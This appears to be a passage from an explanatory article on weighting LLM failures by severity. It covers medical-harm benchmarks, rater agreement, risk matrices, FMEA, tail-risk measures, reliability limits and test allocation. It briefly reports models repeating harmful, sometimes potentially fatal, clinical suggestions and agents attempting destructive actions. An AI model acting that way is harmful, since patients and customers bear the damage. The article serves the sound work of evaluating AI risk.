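Lei and colleagues try to build a finer scale from comparisons. They show LLM graders four questions at a time and ask which one would have the worst consequences if a model failed on it, and which the mildest. A statistical model turns these choices into a score for each question, and a formula converts the score into a measure of harm. No grader has to give a number, but the choices show only which failure is worse, and the formula determines how much worse. If every grader agreed that a death is worse than a broken leg, we still wouldn't know whether it is ten or a thousand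 times worse.

With these penalties, models of similar accuracy got quite different scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered about 60.5% of the answerable questions correctly, but Gemini scored 0.82 out of 1 and MiMo scored 0.75. Part of the gap comes from questions that have no proper answer, which Gemini declined 90% of the time and MiMo 82%, so the scores alone don't show that Gemini's mistakes were less severe.

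### NOHARM: potential harm in medical advice

NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how often medical advice from LLMs could do severe harm. Its 2026 version starts from 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a doctor wrote to a specialist at Stanford Health Care for advice. The researchers altered details to hide the patients' identities.

In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, and her doctor asks whether she can continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and giving protective drugs beforehand. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

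To grade such answers, the researchers needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. Eight LLMs proposed 17,278 actions, both good and bad, and the researchers merged them into 4,249. Three doctors independently rated every action from 1 to 9, which makes 12,747 ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The doctor should do this | Mild, moderate or severe if the answer omits it |
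| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe if the answer recommends it |

The definitions of harm come from the WHO. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. An LLM grader then matches each answer to the list.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent LLMs and four specialised clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

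The researchers also assessed doing nothing, which had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can't involve a harmful recommendation, so this figure consists entirely of omissions, and a test that looked only for harmful statements would give doing nothing a perfect score. Every LLM did less potential harm than doing nothing, but the worst one's rate was still two thirds as high.

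Doing nothing is a weak comparison, though, because a real patient would normally get some care. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with 101 general doctors, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. Doctors scored higher with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. Even with GPT-5.4, they scored lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions it had made. The trial graded written plans, so it doesn't show what would have happened to patients.

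The benchmark also includes 1,000 altered cases, ten for each original, that change details such as the medical history in ways that shouldn't affect the advice. Every model did worse on them, though performance dropped less for the clinical tools than for the general LLMs.

The large share of omissions probably exaggerates the danger somewhat. The LLM grader is strict and often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many omissions involve counselling or follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. Asking for a complete answer improved the general LLMs' scores. The rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, not how often patients were injured. Researchers also selected the cases for their detail and clinical significance. The lowest rate is only about three cases in a hundred.

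NOHARM's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. That is sensible for ranking models, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. The 2.9% to 24.6% range doesn't depend on the weights.

### Do models avoid the worst errors?

Severity classes can also show whether a system is more careful when more is at stake. Lopez and colleagues gave models 61 published medical cases together with notes from an imaginary inexperienced doctor, who had missed the right diagnosis and suggested some harmful next steps. They ran each case 20 times on 21 configurations of eight models, and checked how often the models repeated the 246 harmful suggestions. These are the averages:

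| Class of the suggestion | Repeated in at least one run | Repeated in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the worst suggestions less often, but still repeated about a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, while Gemini 3 Pro with its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. The published percentages imply that only 27 suggestions were potentially fatal, so each one changes a model's percentage by almost four points.

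### ERRORQUAKE: equal error rates, different errors

If all models made the same mixture of mild and severe errors, the error rate alone would be enough to compare them. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested this assumption on 21 open models with 10,000 factual questions in fields such as law and history. LLM graders scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented) in half-point steps.

The main measure comes from earthquake research. If N(m) is the number of errors that score at least m, then

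$$\log_{10} N(m) \approx a - b\,m$$

The slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as they get more severe. Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer at b = 1 and about three times rarer at b = 0.5. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes when humans scored the answers, and 31 did when LLMs scored them. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the human study that Wang describes in detail covers only 519 answers from 15 models.

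Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have the same error rate and very different slopes. However, the published counts don't support the conclusion that DeepSeek's errors are worse. The first two rows of this table show that pair, and the other two show a pair with a clearer difference:

| Model | Error rate | Slope | Answers per 1,000 scoring 2 or more | 2.5 or more | 3 or more |
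|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 69 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 100 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 56 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 58.9% | 0.91 | 161 | 18 | 7.6 |

DeepSeek has no more of the worst errors than Ministral, even though its slope is lower and a lower slope should mean more of them. The slopes aren't comparable because the fitting method used a different starting score for each model, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral. When Wang fitted Ministral's slope from 0.5 as well, it fell to 0.53, below DeepSeek's.

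The counts are better evidence. Mistral Medium 3 has more errors than Qwen3-Next-80B at every level in the table, despite an almost equal error rate. Fifty-eight pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly in how many answers scored 3 or more. The largest ratio of these errors in the published counts for such a pair is about 3.5, although Wang describes differences of an order of magnitude.

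Wang set criteria for success before seeing the results, and reports the failures along with the successes:

| Check | Criterion | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with similar error rates and different slopes | At least 3 | 85 (people) or 31 (LLMs) | Passed |
| Slopes stay stable with half the data | Variation below 0.15 | 0.143 | Passed |
| Errors on easy questions predict which models make the most major errors on hard ones | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 | Failed |
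| The predicted number of major errors is within a factor of 1.5 | At least 65% of models | 19% | Failed |
| A coarser scale ranks the models the same way | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven points, 0.16 with five | Failed |
| Correcting for graders who exaggerate keeps the ranking | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 | Narrowly failed |

The slope's most serious problem as a measure is that it fails with coarser scales. A model's rank depends on half-point distinctions, but human ratings in a pilot study reliably separated only six of the nine levels. The finding that larger models have a greater share of extreme errors is also fragile, because the correlation changes sign when every slope starts from the same score.

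ERRORQUAKE also measures how wrong an answer is and gives little weight to its consequences. On its scale, a wrong year for a major event scores 2 and a non-existent book scores 4, so a wrong drug dose might well score lower than the book. The study is decent evidence that models with equal error rates can differ in how badly wrong their answers are, but it doesn't show whether they differ in how much harm they do.

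### How well raters agree

Two people may put the same failure in different classes. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, two clinicians chose the same WHO class for 78% of 114 suggestions. Their kappa was 0.72, which is good agreement.

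NOHARM reports even higher agreement among its doctors, 95.5%, but it counts three ratings as agreeing if they are within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. The figure is good evidence that the doctors agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad it would be not to do it, so requiring all three to choose "severe" is a reasonable precaution.

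Experts agree less in other areas. *DisaBench* (2026) had four people rate prompts for harm to disabled people. They ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order but agreed only moderately on severity, and their individual median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 LLM replies about mental health for safety and quality, and their ratings agreed little. The intraclass correlation was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means that raters always give the same score and about 0 means that their scores are unrelated. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake can be fatal.

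LLM graders are cheaper than people, but they tend to agree less with one another. In ERRORQUAKE, the intraclass correlation was 0.37 between two LLM graders and 0.66 between individual human raters. The LLMs also overrated severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, they flagged every answer that a person scored 2.5 or higher, but a person had scored only 18% of the flagged answers that high.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five LLMs score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. The correlations between pairs of graders were only 0.23 to 0.53. The strictest and most lenient graders had the highest correlation, but their average scores differed by a factor of two, so they tended to agree on which answers were worse but not on how bad they were. The most lenient grader had also written the answers.

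Comparisons of LLM severity ratings with expert judgments have given mixed results. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM's severity ratings of 100 counselling conversations with two experts' verdicts of harmful or not harmful. The LLM matched the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the conversations were harmful, so raters would often agree by chance. For example, two raters who each called 80% of conversations harmful at random would agree on 68% of them.

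Some disagreements about severity are extreme. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of how chatbots handled users at risk of suicide with clinicians' ratings. In the most common mismatch, about 46 of 232 disagreements, GPT-4o assigned a rating of high potential for harm to what a clinician had rated as best practice.

People and LLMs may also differ in which errors they rate as severe. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people and several older LLMs to score image descriptions that each contained one error. When people could see the image, they scored descriptions with the wrong clothing colour about 20 points lower, out of 100, than those with the wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about the same. These scores measure the quality of a description, so they don't show how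 LLMs would judge harm.

Raters often agree more on which failures are worse than on how severe each one is. Comparing two systems with the same graders is therefore safer than quoting one system's rate of severe failures, which could double with a stricter grader. As with pass/fail grading, experts should still check a sample from each system.

### Is severity a value judgement?

One objection to measuring severity is that the ratings aren't really measurements, because they depend on what the rater cares about. Jafari and colleagues found some support for this when they interviewed their psychiatrists, who explained their ratings by coherent but different approaches to treatment. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third stressed the patient's culture. A longer rubric or more raters wouldn't remove that disagreement, and an average of the three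 ratings might reflect an approach that none of them would use. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the ratings separate.

The objection is partly right. Doctors can find out whether a dose would put a patient in hospital, but no experiment can show how many lost refunds are as bad as one hospital stay. However, leaving severity out is also a judgement about how bad failures are. A plain failure rate gives every failure a weight of 1, so a clumsy sentence counts as much as a fatal overdose, though hardly anyone believes they are equally bad.

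This reply doesn't justify any particular set of weights, so testers should publish the number of failures in each class and let readers apply their own. They should also state whose harm counts. NOHARM told its doctors to ignore financial harm, while No-Harm-Jury gives economic harm a tenth of the total weight, a figure it chose itself.

The rule for settling disagreements also involves a judgement. If two doctors call an error severe and the third calls it moderate, NOHARM records it as moderate, to avoid false alarms about severe harm. When the two clinicians in Lopez and colleagues' study disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe class, to avoid missing severe harm.

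## Combining likelihood and severity into risk

Neither a failure rate nor a severity rating is enough to compare an assistant that often misspells street names with one that occasionally deletes a customer's records. To combine likelihood and severity, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? They define risk as the full list of answers, which they write as a set of triplets:

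$$R = \{(s_i,\ p_i,\ x_i)\}, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, such as the assistant deleting the wrong record, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ is the damage it does.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. Likewise, an agent's ability to delete records is a hazard, and the risk depends on safeguards such as backups.

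The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it is (European Commission, *Article 3*), but doesn't specify how to combine them. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a summary of a German research project, points out that the word "risk" suggests a calculation, while the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement.

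### Expected harm

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

$$\text{expected harm per run} = P(\text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{failure}]$$

The last term is the average severity of the runs that fail. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, notes that engineers often measure consequences in money, so the result is in euros per year. Pan and colleagues describe the same product as a simple measure of an AI system's risk.

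Suppose a customer-service assistant handles 100,000 requests a month. A wrong answer to a general question counts as one unit of harm, and the other severity figures, also invented, are relative to that. A failure on an account-access request means the assistant lets a stranger into somebody's account.

| Request | Number | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
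| General question | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Refund | 18,000 | 2% | 360 | 20 | 7,200 |
| Account access | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.17% | 1,170 | 23.9 on average | 28,000 |

The assistant fails 1,170 times, with a pass rate of 98.8%. Only 10 of those failures involve account access, but they account for 71% of the expected harm. General questions make up 68% of the failures and 3% of the expected harm.

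The pass rate can therefore improve while the assistant becomes more dangerous. Suppose a new version halves the failure rate on general questions but doubles it on account access. The number of failures drops to 780 and the pass rate rises to 99.2%, but expected harm rises by 70%, to 47,600.

The severity in the formula has to be the average severity of failures. Averaging over all requests instead gives 44.4. Multiplying that by the failure rate of 1.17% gives an expected harm of 0.52 per request, almost twice the correct 0.28, because the model fails least often on the most dangerous requests.

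### How far the ranking depends on the severity figures

The figure of 2,000 for account access is a judgement, and other values change the picture:

| Harm of one account-access failure | Expected harm from account access | Share of total harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 2% | Third |
| 200 | 2,000 | 20% | Second |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 71% | First |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 96% | First |

Account access ranks first whenever one failure does more than 720 units of harm, which is 36 times the harm of a wrong refund. Publishing this break-even value lets readers accept the ranking without agreeing on a figure of 2,000. They only need to think that letting a stranger into an account is more than 36 times as bad as a wrong refund.

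Sampling error matters less here than disagreement about severity. If the 0.5% comes from 10 failures in 2,000 test runs, its 95% Wilson interval is about 0.27% to 0.92%. The expected harm from account access is then between about 10,900 and 36,700, so it still ranks first. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about 3.4, and two reasonable people could easily differ by more than that about the harm of one failure.

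### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating expected harm. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other, and the colour of each cell gives the priority of the failures in it. Red usually means urgent, yellow moderate and green low:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
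| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 in three equal bands, and risk is their product. A failure with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 is in the middle cell, which is yellow, and its risk is about 0.12. A failure with likelihood 0.30 and severity 1 is in a green cell, which ranks below yellow, but its risk is 0.30.

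Recolouring the cells wouldn't solve this, as Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. On a graph of likelihood against severity, failures of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more severe failure must be less likely to carry the same risk. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge runs through both cells. Points just above the curve in the green cell have a higher risk than points just below it in the red cell.

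Cox therefore sets a lower standard, that every red risk should be greater than every green one. He also requires that the rating not jump straight from green to red as likelihood and severity steadily increase, and that equal risks get the same colour as far as red and green are concerned. For a 3×3 matrix with three colours, only the grid above meets all these conditions. In this grid every unlikely failure is green, however severe. With equal bands "unlikely" means anything below 33%, so an assistant that leaked customers' data on one request in ten would be rated green.

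The matrix does worst when severe failures are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a 2×2 matrix in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. Take 0.75 as the constant and 0.5 as the boundary between low and high:

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Actual risk |
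|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (low) | 0.40 (low) | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.10 (low) | 0.65 (high) | Medium | 0.065 |

In this example every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for such reversals in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix never gave an infection a higher colour than one with a greater calculated risk. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding four artificial points from a curve fitted to the data. However, the green cells covered a thousandfold range of risk.

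Multiplying likelihood by severity has its own difficulties. Vatanpour and colleagues rate HIV as 1,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr virus. In their data, 90% of donors have Epstein-Barr and one in a million has HIV, so the risk from Epstein-Barr comes out 900 times as high as the risk from HIV. Readers who find this result absurd are disagreeing with the severity ratings.

Defenders of matrices stress that the tool is simple. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists as an advantage that matrices quickly show which issues are most significant. Talbot, a risk consultant, agrees with most of the critics' findings but objects that they study a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the information people put into it. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as a way to start a discussion, as long as people don't treat a cell's colour as the decision.

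However, risk matrices often seem to be poorly defined. JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Cox writes that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

A risk matrix works better with logarithmic scales for likelihood and severity, which Levine (2012) proposes in *Improving risk matrices*. If each band covers a tenfold range, a tester can rank cells by adding their two band numbers. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range of risk, but two failures can be ranked in the wrong order only if their totals differ by one. Readers may overlook how fast such a scale rises. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people. They found that people understood a matrix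 better when its labels grew geometrically, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, than when they ran from 1 to 5, and that a matrix wasn't always clearer than a paragraph of text.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) keeps the matrix for weather warnings but adds a method for checking afterwards how good the warnings were. Many other users of risk matrices have no way to make such a check.

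*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people often favour risk matrices when they have little or no data. That reason is weaker for LLMs, because testers can usually measure likelihood by running the system. Severity is still a judgement, but replacing a measured failure rate of 0.5% with "low" loses information.

### Risk priority numbers

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail, with the causes and effects. Many teams then rank these failures by a risk priority number, the product of three scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection. A high detection score means that staff are unlikely to notice the failure in time. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital study, used this method to find weak points in how tissue samples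 travel from the operating theatre to the laboratory.

The product can rank a minor failure above a disastrous one:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lets a stranger into an account | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The assistant sends a refund a day late | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* points out that these scores are ordinal, like the WHO's classes of harm, so multiplying them isn't valid. If each point on every scale stood for a tenfold increase, the right way to combine the scores would be to add them, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. The account failure would then get 14 and the late refund 12, so the account failure would be 100 times as great a risk. Multiplying the scores reliably ranks the risks correctly only if a score of 10 means ten times as much as a score of 1.

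Multiplying the underlying probabilities and amount of harm is valid. If 2% of refunds are wrong, an employee misses one in ten of those errors, and each missed error does 20 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.04 units per refund.

Listing the failures seems to be the useful part, and the priority number only sorts the list. Defenders of the number can make this point, but it is also a reason to do without the number. Pan and colleagues' FMEA table for AI systems gives the causes, warning signs and controls for each failure, without priority numbers. For unsafe actions, the warning signs include attempts to make destructive calls, and the controls include limited permissions and a way to undo changes. The car industry's 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook replaced the priority number with a table of action priorities that gives the most weight to severity.

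### When an average hides a catastrophe

A more basic problem, which better scales can't fix, is that two assistants can have the same expected harm even when few companies would regard them as equally risky. The assistant in the three-request example (C) has an expected harm of 28,000 a month. Assistant D normally makes no mistakes, but each month it has a 1% chance of a single disaster, such as publishing every customer's details, with a harm of 2.8 million. Its expected harm is also 28,000 a month.

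Kaplan and Garrick say that defining risk as probability times consequence is misleading, because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless cite Kaplan and Garrick as the source for multiplying the two, though they also report separately how often agents break rules and how severe the violations are.

An average is a good guide when the total harm is likely to be close to it. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* discusses when this holds, for example when the total is the sum of many separate projects. If failures are independent, C's monthly harm has a standard deviation of about 6,300, so it will usually be between 15,000 and 41,000. D's has a standard deviation of about 280,000, because D does no harm in 99 months out of 100 and 2.8 million in the other, so its monthly total is never near the average of 28,000.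 But failures of the same LLM may not be independent, because one faulty change to its instructions can make it give thousands of customers the same wrong answer.

Someone who prefers C can give D's disaster a higher severity, perhaps because it would bankrupt the company. Kaplan and Garrick generalize this with a utility function that converts each amount of damage into a measure of how bad it is before any averaging. This approach works in principle, but the comparison then depends on one number that nobody can measure. Kaplan and Garrick also warn that averaging loses a lot of information.

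Pan and colleagues think the severity of AI agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. If failures become ten times rarer each time their harm grows tenfold, those that do 1 million to 10 million units of harm add as much to the expected harm as those that do 1 to 10 units. A test that is too small to include the worst failures will usually underestimate the expected harm.

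### Measures of the worst outcomes

Kaplan and Garrick prefer a risk curve, which shows, for each amount of harm, the chance of at least that much. Out of 100,000 requests to assistant C, 1,170 lead to a harm of 1 or more, 370 to a harm of 20 or more, and 10 to a harm of 2,000 or more. With ordered severity classes, the curve is the share of runs that fail at or above each class, so it needs no weights.

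Other measures reduce the worst outcomes to one number. A percentile gives the level that only a stated share of outcomes reach or exceed. Expected shortfall is the average harm within that share. The worst 0.1% of C's requests are 10 account failures and 90 wrong refunds, so the 99.9th percentile is a harm of 20. The expected shortfall is

$$\frac{10 \times 2{,}000 + 90 \times 20}{100} = 218$$

If each account failure caused 2 million units of harm instead of 2,000, the percentile would still be 20, but the expected shortfall would rise to about 200,000. Expected shortfall is therefore the better measure for rare disasters.

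The gap between C and D also depends on whether the tester looks at single requests or whole months. For the worst 0.1% of requests, D's expected shortfall is 280, not far above C's 218, because nearly all of those requests do no harm. For the worst 1% of months, expected shortfall is 2.8 million for D and about 47,000 for C.

These measures depend on the rarest events, which an ordinary test is unlikely to contain. They also cover only the failures that somebody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for all other failures and estimating its probability from the fact that none has happened yet. If 100,000 requests have produced no unlisted failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three. At 2,000 units of harm each, such failures could add 6,000 to C's monthly total. If they were as bad as D's disaster, they could add 8.4 million.

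### A separate limit for each severity class

A company can avoid averaging by setting a maximum failure rate for each class of severity. Aviation works this way. Rabanser and colleagues cite the best-known limit, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The agency's guidance on aircraft systems has looser limits for less serious classes:

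| Class of failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, sets four levels of reliability based on how much the equipment must reduce risk. The strictest level, SIL 4, requires equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as one in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the SIL 4 range.

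With a separate limit for each class of failure, better answers to general questions can't make up for more break-ins. If the company allows at most one account failure per 100,000 requests, assistant C fails because it has ten, whatever its pass rate. The company also doesn't have to decide how many refunds equal a break-in, but someone still has to choose the limits and classify each failure.

The limit for each kind of failure must also account for how many kinds there are. The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation that does this. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Dividing that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one in a billion for each. If a company allowed its assistant 50 kinds of catastrophic failure at one in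 a million each, it would be accepting a total risk of one in 20,000.

Limits also don't help to choose between systems that meet all of them. A system just inside every limit passes, and so does one that is ten times safer. Expected harm is useful for choosing between these systems, because the limits have already excluded any system with too many catastrophes.

### Failures that no gain can offset

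Under a stricter approach, no benefit can justify certain failures. Rabanser and colleagues set a hard constraint that none of their safety measures may get worse. A team following this rule would reject a version that let more strangers into accounts, however much better it answered other questions. The team therefore couldn't use thousands of small improvements to justify a catastrophe.

A rule that a new version must be at least as safe as the old one is hard to apply literally to measured rates. An equally safe version will look worse by chance in nearly half of all comparisons. A rule that a failure must never happen would exclude almost every LLM, because sampled text nearly always has some small chance of containing the failure. This second rule works best for actions that ordinary code can block, where the probability can be zero.

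Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk shouldn't be judged by itself, because no risk is acceptable without some benefit in return, and even a small risk is unacceptable if another option gives the same benefit more safely. If human staff let a stranger in on 1% of account-access requests, giving them these requests instead of assistant C because C fails on 0.5% would double the number of break-ins. This is a good argument against absolute constraints when the alternative can fail in the same way.

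### Limits that testing alone can't demonstrate

A company that sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours also needs evidence that its system meets that limit. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about software whose failure could kill people, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

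They also rejected the common shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail on one run in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one run in 10 billion. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail on one run in 10 million, which is 1,000 times as often. Ruling out such a small overlap takes about as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save. Having one LLM check another raises the same problem. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates makes the pair look safer than it is.

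Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose that a tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

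$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the tester needs 99,000 hours without a failure. A tester with good reason to expect a reliable system can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those earlier reasons, not from the test.

Later work has looked for such reasons in the design. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a complex system with a backup so simple that engineers might prove it correct. Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a run, and b the chance that the backup has any fault at all. Then

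$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p \times b$$

If a system fails on one input in 1,000 and its backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on the same input is at most one in a million. Multiplying the two is justified because whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the input. A line of code that blocks oversized refunds could be the backup for an LLM, but only against the failures it covers. The backup's chance of containing a fault is a judgement about the quality of the proof that it is correct, and testing can't confirm that chance to such precision.

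Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers have to follow more thorough design and checking procedures when a failure would be more severe. Aviation regulators don't expect them to show a failure rate of one in a billion for software.

A popular LLM builds up a usage record much faster than an aircraft does. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, so it reaches three billion in little more than a day. OpenAI could in principle use those messages to find out quickly whether a failure happens more than once in a billion messages. But it would have to detect almost every such failure among billions of harmless replies, and the failures would already have reached users by then.

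## Deciding what to test first and how much

A team limited to 10,000 runs has to decide how to divide them among requests, and the best division depends on what the team wants to learn. It may want to estimate the total harm the system does, find unknown failures, or show that a known failure is rarer than some limit. Runs chosen for one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

### Estimating total harm

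Assistant C, the customer-service assistant with an expected harm of 28,000 units a month, receives 80% general questions, 18% refund requests and 2% account-access requests. A tester who divides 10,000 runs in the same proportions would use 8,000 for general questions, 1,800 for refund requests and 200 for account access. Account access fails 0.5% of the time, so 200 runs produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.995²⁰⁰) that they produce none. The tester would estimate the monthly harm at about 8,000 units after seeing no account-access failures, 28,000 after one and 48,000 after two.

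A better division comes from looking at how much each run reduces the error. For requests of class c, let $w_c$ be the share of use, $s_c$ the average severity of a failure, $p_c$ the failure rate and $n_c$ the number of runs. The estimated harm per request is the sum of $w_c s_c \hat p_c$, and its variance is

$$\sum_c \frac{w_c^2\,s_c^2\,p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}$$

One more run in class c lowers this by about $w_c^2 s_c^2 p_c(1-p_c)/n_c^2$. If that reduction were larger in one class than in another, moving a run between them would help, so at the best division it is equal in every class. Taking square roots gives

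$$n_c \propto w_c \times s_c \times \sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

Without the severity term, this is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For assistant C, the three products are 0.080, 0.504 and 2.821, so account access should get 2.821/3.405, or 83%, of the runs:

| | Runs by traffic | Runs by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| General question | 8,000 | 230 |
| Refund | 1,800 | 1,480 |
| Account access | 200 | 8,290 |
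| Standard error of monthly harm | 20,000 | 3,400 |
| Standard error of the overall failure rate | 0.11 points | 0.52 points |

A team that allocated runs in proportion to traffic would need about 345,000 of them to estimate the harm as precisely as the formula does with 10,000. But the formula makes the estimate of the overall failure rate about five times less precise, because most failures occur on general questions, which get only 230 runs. A team that wants to publish a pass rate should therefore allocate its runs in proportion to traffic.

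Nearly all of the gain comes from weighting failures by severity. If every failure counted the same, the formula would save only about 2% of the runs compared with allocating them in proportion to traffic. Rare failures also take more runs to measure, so account access gets 83% of the runs even though it causes 71% of the harm.

The formula assumes that each run uses a fresh request and that every failure in a class is equally severe. If severity varies a lot within a class, the tester should replace $s_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$ with the standard deviation of the harm per run.

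### Guessing the failure rates first

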